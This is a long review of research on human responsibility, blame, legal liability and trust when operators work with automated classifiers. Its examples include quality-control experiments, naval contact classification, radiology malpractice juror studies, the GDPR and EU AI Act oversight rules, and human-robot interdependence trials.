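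The first experiment simulated quality control in a factory. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University saw rectangles on a screen and decided whether each one stood for an intact or a defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but the two ranges overlapped. Forty per cent of the items were defective. A red or green square showed the aid's classification at the same time as the rectangle, so the design was a recommendation. Participants earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

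For half the participants, the ranges overlapped a lot, which gave them a d′ of 1. The other half had a d′ of 2.3. Everyone worked through 100 items with each of two aids, one with a d′ of 1 and one with a d′ of 2.3. The first 50 items with each aid were mainly for learning.

A second experiment with 30 students kept the participants' d′ at 1 and the aid's at 2.3, and varied the aid's criterion. One aid used the criterion that suited the participants' scoring system. The other used a much lower criterion, which caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of intact ones, so only about half of its red signals were right.

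| Participant's d′ | Aid's d′ | Theoretical responsibility | Measured responsibility | Self-rating (1–7) | Team d′ achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, matching criterion | 12% | 43% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, very low criterion | 73% | 85% | 4.2 | 1.0 |

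The model predicted the order of the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.98 between theoretical and measured responsibility across the six rows, but its predicted levels could be far off. According to the model, participants with poor information and an excellent aid should have kept 12% of the responsibility. They took 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Their team d′ was 2.0, when copying the aid would have given them 2.3. Douer and Meyer concluded that these participants overestimated their own ability relative to the aid's. Bartlett and McCarley found the same under-use of good aids, which is measured here as a share of responsibility.

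With the very low criterion, the aid was as sensitive as before, but its many red signals were hard to use, and participants mostly went back to their own judgement. The model predicts that they should, but not to this extent. The green signal appeared on only about a fifth of the items but was right 99% of the time, and participants gave it far too little weight. They ended with a d′ of 1.0, no better than their own eyesight allowed. They also rated this aid's ability at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the equally sensitive aid whose criterion matched their own.

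The self-ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with measured responsibility across the six conditions. Douer and Meyer take this to mean that people judge their own contribution quite accurately. But the questions were about whether participants had used the aid's signals, had relied on them more than on their own ability, and could have done as well without the aid. Honest answers to these questions show that people know roughly how much they relied on an aid, but a person may rely on it heavily and still feel fully responsible for the result.

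Another question asked more directly whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Average agreement was 5.9 out of 7 for the poor aid. For the good aid, it was 5.0 among the accurate participants and 4.3 among the others. Even when the model's estimate of the human share of responsibility was 12%, participants on average agreed slightly that the human remained responsible.

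The responsibility ratings depended more on how good the aid seemed than on what participants had contributed. Douer and Meyer suggest giving operators continuous feedback on their own and the aid's performance, and on their unique contribution. That seems sensible, but all the participants were students doing a simple task with immediate feedback, whereas an operator at sea may wait weeks to learn what a contact was.

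### A high score is not a good score

More responsibility is not always better, even where rules call for meaningful human control. The next table applies the formula to six imaginary operators in the naval example. All have the same radar data and automation, but the last two ignore or defy what they see.

| How the operator behaves | Agreement with the automation | Responsibility | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
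| Always copies the label | 100% | 0 | 84% |
| Uses the label ideally | 92% | 0.41 | 87% |
| Answers first and switches in 1 of every 20 disagreements | 70% | 0.88 | 78% |
| Never sees the label | 69% | 0.90 | 77% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Always gives the opposite class | 0% | 0 | 16% |

The coin-flipper gets the highest score. This operator causes the answers, in that nothing else predicts them, but a captain would not want this kind of human contribution. The operator who copies the label scores 0 but outperforms everyone except the ideal operator. If the automation were much better, copying would be close to ideal, and a low score would be a sign of good judgement.

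The last row is a more serious problem. An operator who always contradicts the automation causes every team error that the automation alone would have avoided, yet scores 0 because the label perfectly predicts the operator's answer. Real operators don't behave like this, but the case shows that the formula measures predictability, which is a fair stand-in for causal influence only when people use an aid more or less as intended.

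The operator who never sees the label should have a responsibility of 1, since the automation has no influence. The formula gives 0.90 because the operator and the automation are often right about the same contacts, which makes their answers correlated. This distortion grows as both become more accurate. If both had a d′ of 3, an operator working in isolation would score 0.54. Douer and Meyer report that the human's responsibility is 40% to 60% when the human and the aid are equally good, and 60% to 80% when they are equally poor. They attribute the difference to how much a good aid can contribute, but some of it must arise because good judges often agree even when they work independently.

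A minimum responsibility score would make a bad safety rule because a manufacturer could meet it by making the aid worse. In the second experiment, giving the aid an unsuitable criterion nearly doubled measured responsibility, from 43% to 85%, and halved the team's d′. The score is more useful as a warning. If the calculated value for a planned system is 0.05, the operator will rarely change anything, and the designer shouldn't count on the operator as a safeguard. The score should always appear next to the accuracy of the team and of the automation alone.

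### One contact, after the fact

All these figures are averages over many contacts, but after a disaster, investigators want to know about a single event. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals, and an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own systems. The chief executive and the two heads of the equities business resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether ignoring a warning justifies such resignations, given how many warnings are false. They propose two measures of human responsibility for a single past event.

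The first concerns the information behind the decision. It requires three estimates of the probability that the contact was hostile: one from the automation's class alone, one from the operator's own evidence alone, and one from both combined in the best way. If the combined estimate is close to the automation's, the automation supplied most of the useful information. If it is close to the operator's, the operator did. Written out, the measure is

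D(combined, automation) / [D(combined, automation) + D(combined, operator)],

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

The worked example in the paper uses the same sensitivities as the naval example, 1.5 for the human and 2.0 for the system, with 20% of cases being signals. Put in naval terms, the automation classifies a contact as "hostile", which by itself makes the probability of an attacker 72%. The operator's evidence strongly suggests a harmless boat, and by itself makes that probability 1%. Together they give 8%. The combined estimate is 0.58 away from the automation's and 0.16 away from the operator's, so the operator's responsibility for the information is 0.58/0.74, or about 79%. The less sensitive judge can therefore supply most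 of the information about a particular contact if their evidence is strong.

The operator rejects the label, and the contact turns out to be an attacker. The second measure asks how reasonable the rejection was at the time. The example gives 10 points for either correct answer, −10 for a false alarm and −20 for a miss. With an 8% chance of an attack, saying "not hostile" has an expected value of 7.6 points and saying "hostile" has one of −8.4. The measure compares the chosen action with the best available one:

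reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action − value of the best action)

The operator chose the better action, so the score is 1. The decision was reasonable but still led to a missed attacker, which happens with about 8 in 100 such decisions.

The principle is sound because it judges the operator by what was knowable before the outcome, but the score depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Saying "hostile" would have been 16 points worse, which gives a reasonableness of practically 0. Dividing all the payoffs by ten would not change the situation, but it would raise the same answer's score to about 0.20. Investigators can use the measure to establish which action was better, but intermediate values mean little without a reason for the scale.

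Douer and Meyer describe an older model, by Chockler and Halpern, that gives a very different answer for the same contact. In it, an agent's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's action made the difference. When the operator's answer takes effect, N is 0, because a different answer would have produced a different outcome. The operator is then fully responsible for every contact, even those where the operator had no information beyond the label. Chockler and Halpern's model measures the operator's power to change the outcome, while ResQu measures how much the operator typically adds to it. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is therefore fully responsible under Chockler and Halpern's model and not responsible at all under ResQu.

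### Does answering first make the operator more responsible?

The experiments on responsibility showed participants the aid's class together with the item, so we can't tell from them whether judging the item before seeing the aid's class changes the operator's share of responsibility. What follows is analysis, not an experimental result.

An ideal operator who answers first gives the same final answers as one who sees the recommendation from the start, so the responsibility score is still 0.41. Answering first raises responsibility only if it changes the operator's final answers, and the experiments on the order of judgements suggest that this can happen for good or bad reasons. The veterinary radiologists who answered first revised their answers in about 5% of disagreements. An operator who revised as rarely with the naval automation would be the third operator in the table above, with a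 responsibility score of 0.88 and accuracy nine percentage points below the ideal operator's. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, physicians became better at telling good advice from bad after making their own diagnosis, so any additional responsibility would have come with better decisions.

Having the operator answer first makes their share of responsibility easier to see and their reliance on the automation easier to detect. With a recommendation, the ideal operator's log for 100 contacts contains only 92 agreements and 8 overruled labels. With comparative classification, the log separates the agreements into two groups. On about 69 contacts the operator and the automation agreed from the start, so either alone would have produced the same class. On 23 the operator switched to the automation's class, so the automation changed the outcome. On the remaining 8 the operator kept a different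 class, so the operator's presence changed the outcome.

Recording the operator's judgment before the label appears also helps investigators of single events, because it is hardest to establish afterwards what the operator's own evidence suggested at that point. A time-stamped entry of "not hostile" is better evidence of this than a recollection after an attack. However, it shows only which way the operator leaned, and the 79% in the worked example depends on how strongly. If the operator also entered a degree of confidence, investigators could estimate that strength too, but every contact would take a few seconds longer.

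## Who is blamed or liable when the classification is wrong?

A time-stamped record of a "not hostile" classification can help an operator explain a decision or help someone build a case against that operator. Suppose the automation labels a contact "hostile", the operator overrules it, and the contact fires a missile. The operator's causal responsibility, which the ResQu measure estimates, is how much they contributed to the classification. Their assigned duty is what the job required them to do. Blame is other people's judgement that the operator did wrong. Legal liability is what a court can impose, such as damages, and depends on the applicable law.

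An operator who copies every label has no causal responsibility by the ResQu measure, but may still have the full duty of classifying contacts. The operator may not feel that duty strongly. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, describes how people who share a task with automation can feel less responsible for it (diffusion of responsibility). Their employer may still expect them to explain and justify every decision.

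### Judging oneself and judging others

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) compared how users and onlookers see the same decisions. Thirty "actors" with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 did the earlier quality-control task, once with an equally sensitive aid and once with a much more sensitive one. Thirty "observers" sat behind them and saw every item, signal, answer and result.

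| Aid's d′ | Ideal responsibility | Measured responsibility | Actors' rating of their own responsibility (1–7) | Observers' rating of it (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 81% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 2.3 | 12% | 49% | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Both groups recognised that the better aid left less for the human to contribute, but observers saw a smaller difference between the aids. Observers did not rate the actors as more responsible overall. The biases appeared mainly with the poorer aid, which was exactly as sensitive as the actors. Actors rated their own ability above that aid's, and observers who had already seen the better aid also rated the actors above it. Observers who saw the poorer aid first rated its ability and the actors' about equally. Douer and Meyer infer that these observers attributed the many errors mainly to the actors' limited ability.

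The responsibility ratings reflected how much the actor seemed to have used and needed the aid, so they measured perceived contribution rather than blame. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) came closer to measuring blame in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* by asking employees of an Israeli cheese factory about costly mistakes. The factory's sensors signal when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and an operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. Because each container empties almost five times a day, 99.975% of the alerts are correct.

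Operators thought they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. An alert is therefore about 99.8% likely to be right even when the operator believes the container still holds milk. Ruining the milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, so the expected cost of flushing is about 11 shekels. Climbing up to look delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels. The best policy is to obey every alert, which makes the operator's causal responsibility zero.

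Five employees judged three invented incidents. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined milk worth 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator among the five thought obeying was mostly correct, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker held the operator responsible. In another, an operator doubted a correct alert and went to check. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker held the operator responsible for that delay too.

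Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. They call the five responses anecdotal. The critics also had a point about the ruined milk, because the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier and a full one lasts about four hours. Anyone who knew this would have recognised the alert as almost certainly false. But the operator was alone on a busy shift, in a factory with about 144 alerts a day, and had no particular reason to ask about this one. A screen showing when each container was last full would have prevented the loss, so the screen's designer is also part of the explanation.

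Larger studies suggest that people blame whoever supervises the automation. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that people judged a supervisor more responsible when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They judged the other parties, such as those who might be liable under existing law, less responsible when the AI was supervised.

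However, *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants in which people blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine, rather than simply preferring to blame humans. Assigned duties therefore matter. If a job description requires an operator to check every label, any wrong label that gets through can look like a broken norm, even if nobody could have checked them all.

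### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for the position of an operator who had little control but takes most of the blame. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator's blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so operators inferred it from another tank's reading. That reading misled them, and they then shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had ignored a filter problem for weeks.

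In the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and control shifted further to the pilots. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. When the aircraft's angle to the airflow became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose brought the warning back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

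Elish objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's or the manager's, though she does not deny that these operators made mistakes. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which overdosed patients in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. A moral crumple zone is more likely when the public learns of a disaster before anyone has established its cause. Elish writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability.

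The concept fits the five designs to different degrees. The table applies it to them, which Elish does not do.

| Design | What the operator controls | When blame could exceed control |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated classification | Whether to intervene, if there is time | The operator is the official supervisor of more contacts than anyone could watch |
| Recommendation | The final class | The operator has no time or independent data to check the label |
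| Comparative classification | A first and a final class | After an attack, the overruled label looks like a clear warning, although most such labels are false |
| Mismatch alert | A first and a final class | The automation had stopped, and the operator took the unchanged screen for agreement |
| Informational support | The only class | A cue is wrong and the operator cannot check it |

Delegation with a nominal supervisor fits best, because the supervisor has a duty but little influence. Comparative classification fits less well if the operator has good data and enough time, because the operator then has real control and could fairly be given some blame for a careless answer. Informational support is not automatically safer for the operator. At Three Mile Island, the operators made their own decisions from a misleading reading.

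### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

Radiologists face this problem when patients sue them. Bernstein and colleagues have tested how people might judge such cases by asking them to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. Participants considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it than if there had been no AI. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) reports that if the AI had missed it too, participants were as likely to side with the radiologist as if there had been no AI.

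Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates, as Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) also reports. The earlier example with rare attackers suggests why. Someone who hears only that the operator ignored a "hostile" label may think the danger was obvious. The danger looks less obvious once they learn that about 19 of every 20 such labels are false.

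A follow-up experiment by Bernstein's team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), tested the effect of the order of judgements. The 282 participants read about a patient with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors gave the patient a blood thinner, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

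Participants considered two versions of a case with the same mistake and the same harm. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's output, 75% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then with it, 53% did.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see two readings as careful judgement and a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The deference explanation is hard to accept because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. It is more likely that two readings simply look more careful than one. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of answering before seeing the AI's output. Doing so would require a third version with two readings, both with the AI's output. AJMC (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether a double reading protects a radiologist when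 the AI misses the abnormality too. Reading a written case is also very different from hearing witnesses and deliberating with other jurors.

The result gives hospitals a reason to use comparative classification, but it could also encourage radiologists to treat the first reading as a formality. A radiologist who clicks "normal" after two seconds and then opens the AI's output has technically read the scan twice, though time stamps would reveal how short the first reading was.

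### A disagreement on record

Any design that stores both the automation's classification and the operator's also records their disagreements. If a woman in the German screening study turned out to have cancer after a radiologist had rejected a safety-net alert, her lawyer could show when the software marked the suspicious spot and when the radiologist dismissed it. Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, warns in Penn State Health News that wrongly disagreeing with the AI will count against the radiologist, which puts pressure on radiologists to defer.

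This pressure can shift a radiologist's criterion for ordering a test. Suppose a missed disease does ten times as much harm to a patient as an unnecessary test. The radiologist should order the test when the probability of disease is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Now suppose the risk of a lawsuit leads the radiologist to give a missed disease twice as much weight in flagged patients. The radiologist will then test these patients when the probability is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Flagged patients with a probability between 5% and 9% will have tests that, on average, do them more harm than good.

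The pressure is mostly to accept positive flags, because a patient is more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over an unnecessary scan. It is therefore strongest with a mismatch alert like the German one, which appears only when the radiologist has found nothing. Comparative classification can also expose the opposite mistake, because the log shows when an operator first gave the right answer and then switched to the automation's wrong one.

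It is better to keep the records, and add the automation's error rates for similar cases and a short reason for the operator's answer, than to delete them. Deletion would protect operators but harm patients and hinder investigators. A reason written at the time, such as "old scar, unchanged since the last scan", is far more useful than an explanation given two years later.

### What European law requires

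Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Automated classification of loan applicants therefore needs one of these exceptions unless an operator genuinely makes the decision.

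In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (Case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice considered decisions that a human formally makes but that mostly follow a score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated automatically. The Court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the agency could avoid its duties by leaving the final decision to the lender, and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

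A recommendation can thus count as the decision even when an operator formally approves it. The judgment moves legal duties towards the organisation that produces the score, which is the reverse of a moral crumple zone. But the Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and frequent agreement alone does not prove excessive reliance, because an accurate operator and an accurate system will often agree independently. A log of staff's first answers from comparative classification could help an organisation show that its staff judged the cases themselves, though this is an inference, since the judgment did not concern that design. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, in a package separate from the changes to the AI Act.

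Article 14 of the AI Act deals with oversight more directly. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations. Article 14 does not specify whether the operator or the automation answers first. Awareness of the bias may be a weak remedy, since experienced veterinary radiologists followed an AI's flags more when they saw the flags from the start.

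For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, Article 14 adds a stricter rule that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the most important uses of the technology.

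Two people who check a match separately may still make the same errors, since both may see the machine's match before they compare the faces. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both will confirm 4% if their errors are independent, but 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the same lookalikes fool both of them. They might share fewer errors if at least one of them compared the face with several candidates before seeing the machine's choice.

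These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from August 2026. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original Act lists medical devices among those products. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the warship.

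Both laws mainly place duties on organisations. Other rules, such as national malpractice law, determine whether an individual radiologist must pay damages for a missed cancer.

### Human judgement over the use of force

The US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is more relevant to the warship. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires people who authorise, direct or operate them to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A review of allied policies on The Cove, an Australian Army website, still describes the directive as the US position.

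The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it might not apply to a classifier that only labels contacts for a navigation display. It could apply if the same classifier were part of a weapon system.

The directive's phrase "appropriate levels" does not require an operator to approve every shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes three Pentagon categories: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. The first two roughly correspond to a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving its wording on human judgement as ambiguous as it was in the 2012 version. The flexible wording lets commanders treat an incoming missile differently from a slow boat near a fishing ground. But a contractor could satisfy it with very different displays,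 and it does not settle whether the operator should judge before seeing the label.

### Does keeping an operator in the decision settle accountability?

Requiring an operator to approve classifications makes it clear who approved a wrong one, but not whether that person had enough time, information and authority to prevent the mistake.

People who confirm classifications need enough time to examine each one. An officer who must confirm forty "hostile" labels in four minutes has six seconds for each. Nobody can study a track in that time, so the officer would be approving the labels without independently examining them. The AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not explicitly mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it.

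The operator also needs evidence that the label does not contain, such as the radar track or an earlier scan. A label and a confidence score are not enough, because both come from the system the operator is supposed to check. The operator should know how often similar labels are wrong and whether the automation is working. At the cheese factory, knowing the time of the last filling could have exposed the false alert.

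To have authority, the operator must be able to reject the classification, delay the action, gather more evidence and stop the automation, without punishment for a reasonable decision that turns out badly. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish objects that automation has redistributed control in the cockpit while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

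An organisation can test whether its operators have what they need to catch wrong labels by planting some in realistic exercises, run at the normal pace of work, and counting how many the operators correct and how many correct labels they wrongly overrule. If they catch only 5 of 100 planted errors, their approval provides little protection. The people who chose the classifier, set its criterion and decided how many contacts each operator must handle could have changed that, so they should share responsibility with the operators.

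## How does working interdependently affect trust and team performance?

An operator with the authority to reject a label still depends on the automation for the track on the screen. The automation can also depend on the operator, for example when only turning the ship would reveal whether a contact is following it. Some researchers argue that this interdependence, in which each party's results depend on what the other does, helps people learn how far to trust a machine, but there is little direct experimental evidence for this. There is far more evidence on whether human-automation teams make good decisions, and on average they do worse than the better of the two would alone.

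### Required and optional dependence

Johnson and Bradshaw, who study human-robot teams, developed the account of interdependence that most of this research uses. IHMC (2017), a research institute for human and machine cognition, defines interdependence as the complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. A dependence is required if neither party can do a step alone. It is optional, or "opportunistic", if one party could do the step alone but the two would do it better or faster together.

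*The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* (Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues) also describes two looser arrangements. In complementary independence, each party does steps the other can't do, but neither helps the other. In complete independence, each could do the whole task alone, and they share only a goal. Partial delegation is close to independence, because the operator and the automation each classify their own contacts. Comparative classification is an optional dependence, because the operator could finish without the automation's answer but may do better with it.

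An earlier paper, *How to make automated systems team players*, named observability and directability as properties that designers should build in from the start. The IHMC account adds predictability. Observability means each party can see the other's actions and state. For example, a display can show when the classifier last received a radar signal. Predictability means each can anticipate what the other will do, so the operator should know which contacts can trigger an alert. Directability means each can influence the other's work. The operator might tell the classifier to ignore a corrupted track, and the classifier might prompt the operator to look at a particular contact.

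### Who can do what on the warship?

An interdependence analysis lists the steps of a job, who can do each one, and how the other party could help. The designer then works out what each party must see to give that help. The table shows this analysis for the contact near the fishing ground.

| Step | Operator | Automation | Dependence | What they must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join radar returns into a track | Can correct mistakes, but is too slow to do it all | Can do it, with some mistakes | Optional | Operator: the returns behind the track. Automation: the operator's corrections |
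| Compare the contact's turns with the ship's | Can do it slowly | Can do it quickly | Optional | Operator: both tracks on one time scale. Automation: the ship's own course |
| Allow for fishing grounds and radio reports | Can do it | Can use only what someone enters as data | Optional | Operator: which facts the automation has used. Automation: the missing facts |
| Turn the ship to test the contact | Can order the turn | Can calculate which turn would be most informative | Optional | Operator: the path to expect from an attacker and from a fishing boat. Automation: when the test began |
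| Classify the contact | Can do it | Can do it | Optional | Operator: the automation's class, at the time that the design allows |
| Check that the automation is working | Can spot some faults, but not from an unchanged screen | Can report a lost signal, but not every fault | Required | Operator: signal status and recent output. Automation: faults that the operator has noticed |

Nearly all the dependencies are optional, so a busy operator can skip them without stopping the work. Most concern the evidence and arise before anyone classifies the contact, so a designer who thinks only about when to show the label would miss them.

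The analysis can also lead to too much sharing. If the operator corrects the track that the classifier uses, both rely on the operator's view of it, and their errors are more likely to coincide. In the earlier naval example, a correlation of 0.5 lowered the team's best possible d′ from 2.50 to 2.08. If sharing evidence had that effect, both sensitivities would have to rise by about 20%, from 1.5 and 2.0 to 1.8 and 2.4, to make up for the loss. Correcting a badly wrong track could easily produce that improvement. Showing the classifier the operator's provisional class probably would not, because it adds no new facts about the contact.

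*Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) adds trust to this kind of analysis. The designer asks how much each party can count on the other to do a step or help with it, which depends on willingness and circumstances as well as ability. An operator who can correct a track may not bother after a dozen false alarms. Centeio Jorge and colleagues evaluated the framework through expert interviews and a focus group, which can establish whether designers find it useful. Only a performance test could show whether it leads to teams that classify more accurately.

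### When people and machines have to act together

Verhagen and colleagues tested the effect of interdependence itself. Eighty participants, most of them aged 18 to 24, had ten minutes to rescue eight injured victims in a computer simulation, together with a virtual agent called RescueBot. The researchers divided them into four groups:

- participants and RescueBot could each remove obstacles and carry victims alone
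- RescueBot could only remove obstacles, and participants could only carry victims
- each could do everything alone, but they were four times faster together
- they had to do everything together

RescueBot also gave three weather warnings. The first correctly told participants to take shelter. The second wrongly told them to carry on working, and RescueBot apologised for it. The third was correct. Anyone caught outside in heavy rain lost ten points out of a maximum of 36. Participants rated their trust in RescueBot after each warning.

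Trust developed differently in the four groups, although the effect was small. Only the two groups that did not act jointly with RescueBot eventually regained the level of trust they had before the mistake. But trust corresponded most closely to how trustworthy RescueBot was in the two groups that did act jointly with it.

The incomplete recovery of trust may therefore be a good sign. When participants first rated RescueBot, its only warning had been right. By the last rating, it had been right twice in three attempts. Someone who trusted it as much as before gave its mistake little weight. Working closely with RescueBot may have made people remember the mistake better, or made them feel more vulnerable to the next one.

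The experiment differs greatly from work in a sonar room. The weather warnings were unrelated to the joint work, so participants could not use what they had learned from carrying victims to judge a forecast. Three warnings also provide very little evidence. The researchers measured trust and whether participants followed the right warnings, so the trust result does not show that interdependent teams classify better.

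When a machine depends on a person's help, the person can also withdraw it. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 participants played two games in which they moved boxes with a simulated robot. Either could carry a light box alone, a medium box was much quicker to carry together, and a heavy box required both. For half the participants, the robot worked badly in the second game, breaking eight boxes, putting four in the wrong place and collecting three out of order.

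Average trust in the faulty robot fell from 4.1 to 1.4 out of 5, while trust in the reliable one hardly changed. When the faulty robot asked for help, participants' average response time rose from 15 seconds in the first game to 30, while the other participants' fell from 12 seconds to 7. The effect on response time was statistically significant but small, and the researchers found no significant effect on how often participants asked the robot for help or carried boxes with it.

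This experiment varied the robot's reliability and gave everyone the same mixture of boxes, so it can't show how interdependence affects trust. It does suggest a risk for designs in which the automation depends on the operator. Operators may take longer to correct the tracks of a classifier that has raised many false alarms, and the uncorrected tracks could then produce more false alarms.

### Does greater trust bring better decisions?

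Trust is well calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the machine is. Raising trust helps if people trust the machine too little, but does harm if they already trust it too much. The same team can trust the machine too little in some cases, rejecting its correct answers, and too much in others, accepting its wrong ones.

In the face-matching experiment in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with recommendations from a simulated face recognition system, which was right on 38 of the 40. The researchers told them that the system was 95% accurate. Participants averaged 82% accuracy alone and 91% with the system, but they would have scored 95% by following every recommendation.

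On average, participants corrected about 1.1 of the system's two errors but overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers. To match the system's accuracy, they could have overturned only 1.1 correct answers, or about 3% of the 38. When automation is right this often, people have many more chances to introduce errors than to correct them.

Before using the system, 130 participants said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they did not. With its help, accuracy typically rose by 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and by about 6 among those who did not. But on the pairs the system got wrong, those who trusted it lost more accuracy. Both groups answered about 78% of these pairs correctly without help, and seeing the system's wrong answer reduced this to 53% among those who trusted it and 67% among those who did not.

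Greater trust went with better decisions overall, mainly because the system was much better at the task than the participants. Fifteen people got every aided pair right by accepting the system's 38 correct answers and rejecting its two wrong ones. The people who matched or beat the system had also done better on their own, averaging 86% compared with 79% for the rest. High trust may be useful to people with the skill to notice the system's errors. However, the researchers did not assign trust at random, so people who trusted the system more may have differed in other ways.

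Participants also seem to have expected to replace some of the system's correct answers with wrong ones. Before the aided pairs, their predictions of their own accuracy with the system's help averaged 81.5%, and only 12 of the 160 expected to be more accurate than the system.

#### Feedback changes reliance without changing trust

A popular explanation of such results is that people compare their trust in an aid with their confidence in themselves, and follow whichever is higher. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students at Tel Aviv University. Participants judged whether products were faulty from the length of bars on a screen. The aid was right 90% of the time for half of them and 70% of the time for the rest. Everyone practised with feedback on whether their answers were right, but only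 half of each group still got this feedback after each answer in the main task, which had 200 trials with the aid.

The table gives average sensitivity. The last row is calculated from Robinson and Sorkin's model, described earlier, assuming that the participant and the aid made independent errors.

| d′ | With the 70% aid | With the 90% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Aid alone | 1.05 | 2.6 |
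| Team without feedback | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Team with feedback | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Team that uses the aid ideally | 2.0 | 2.8 |

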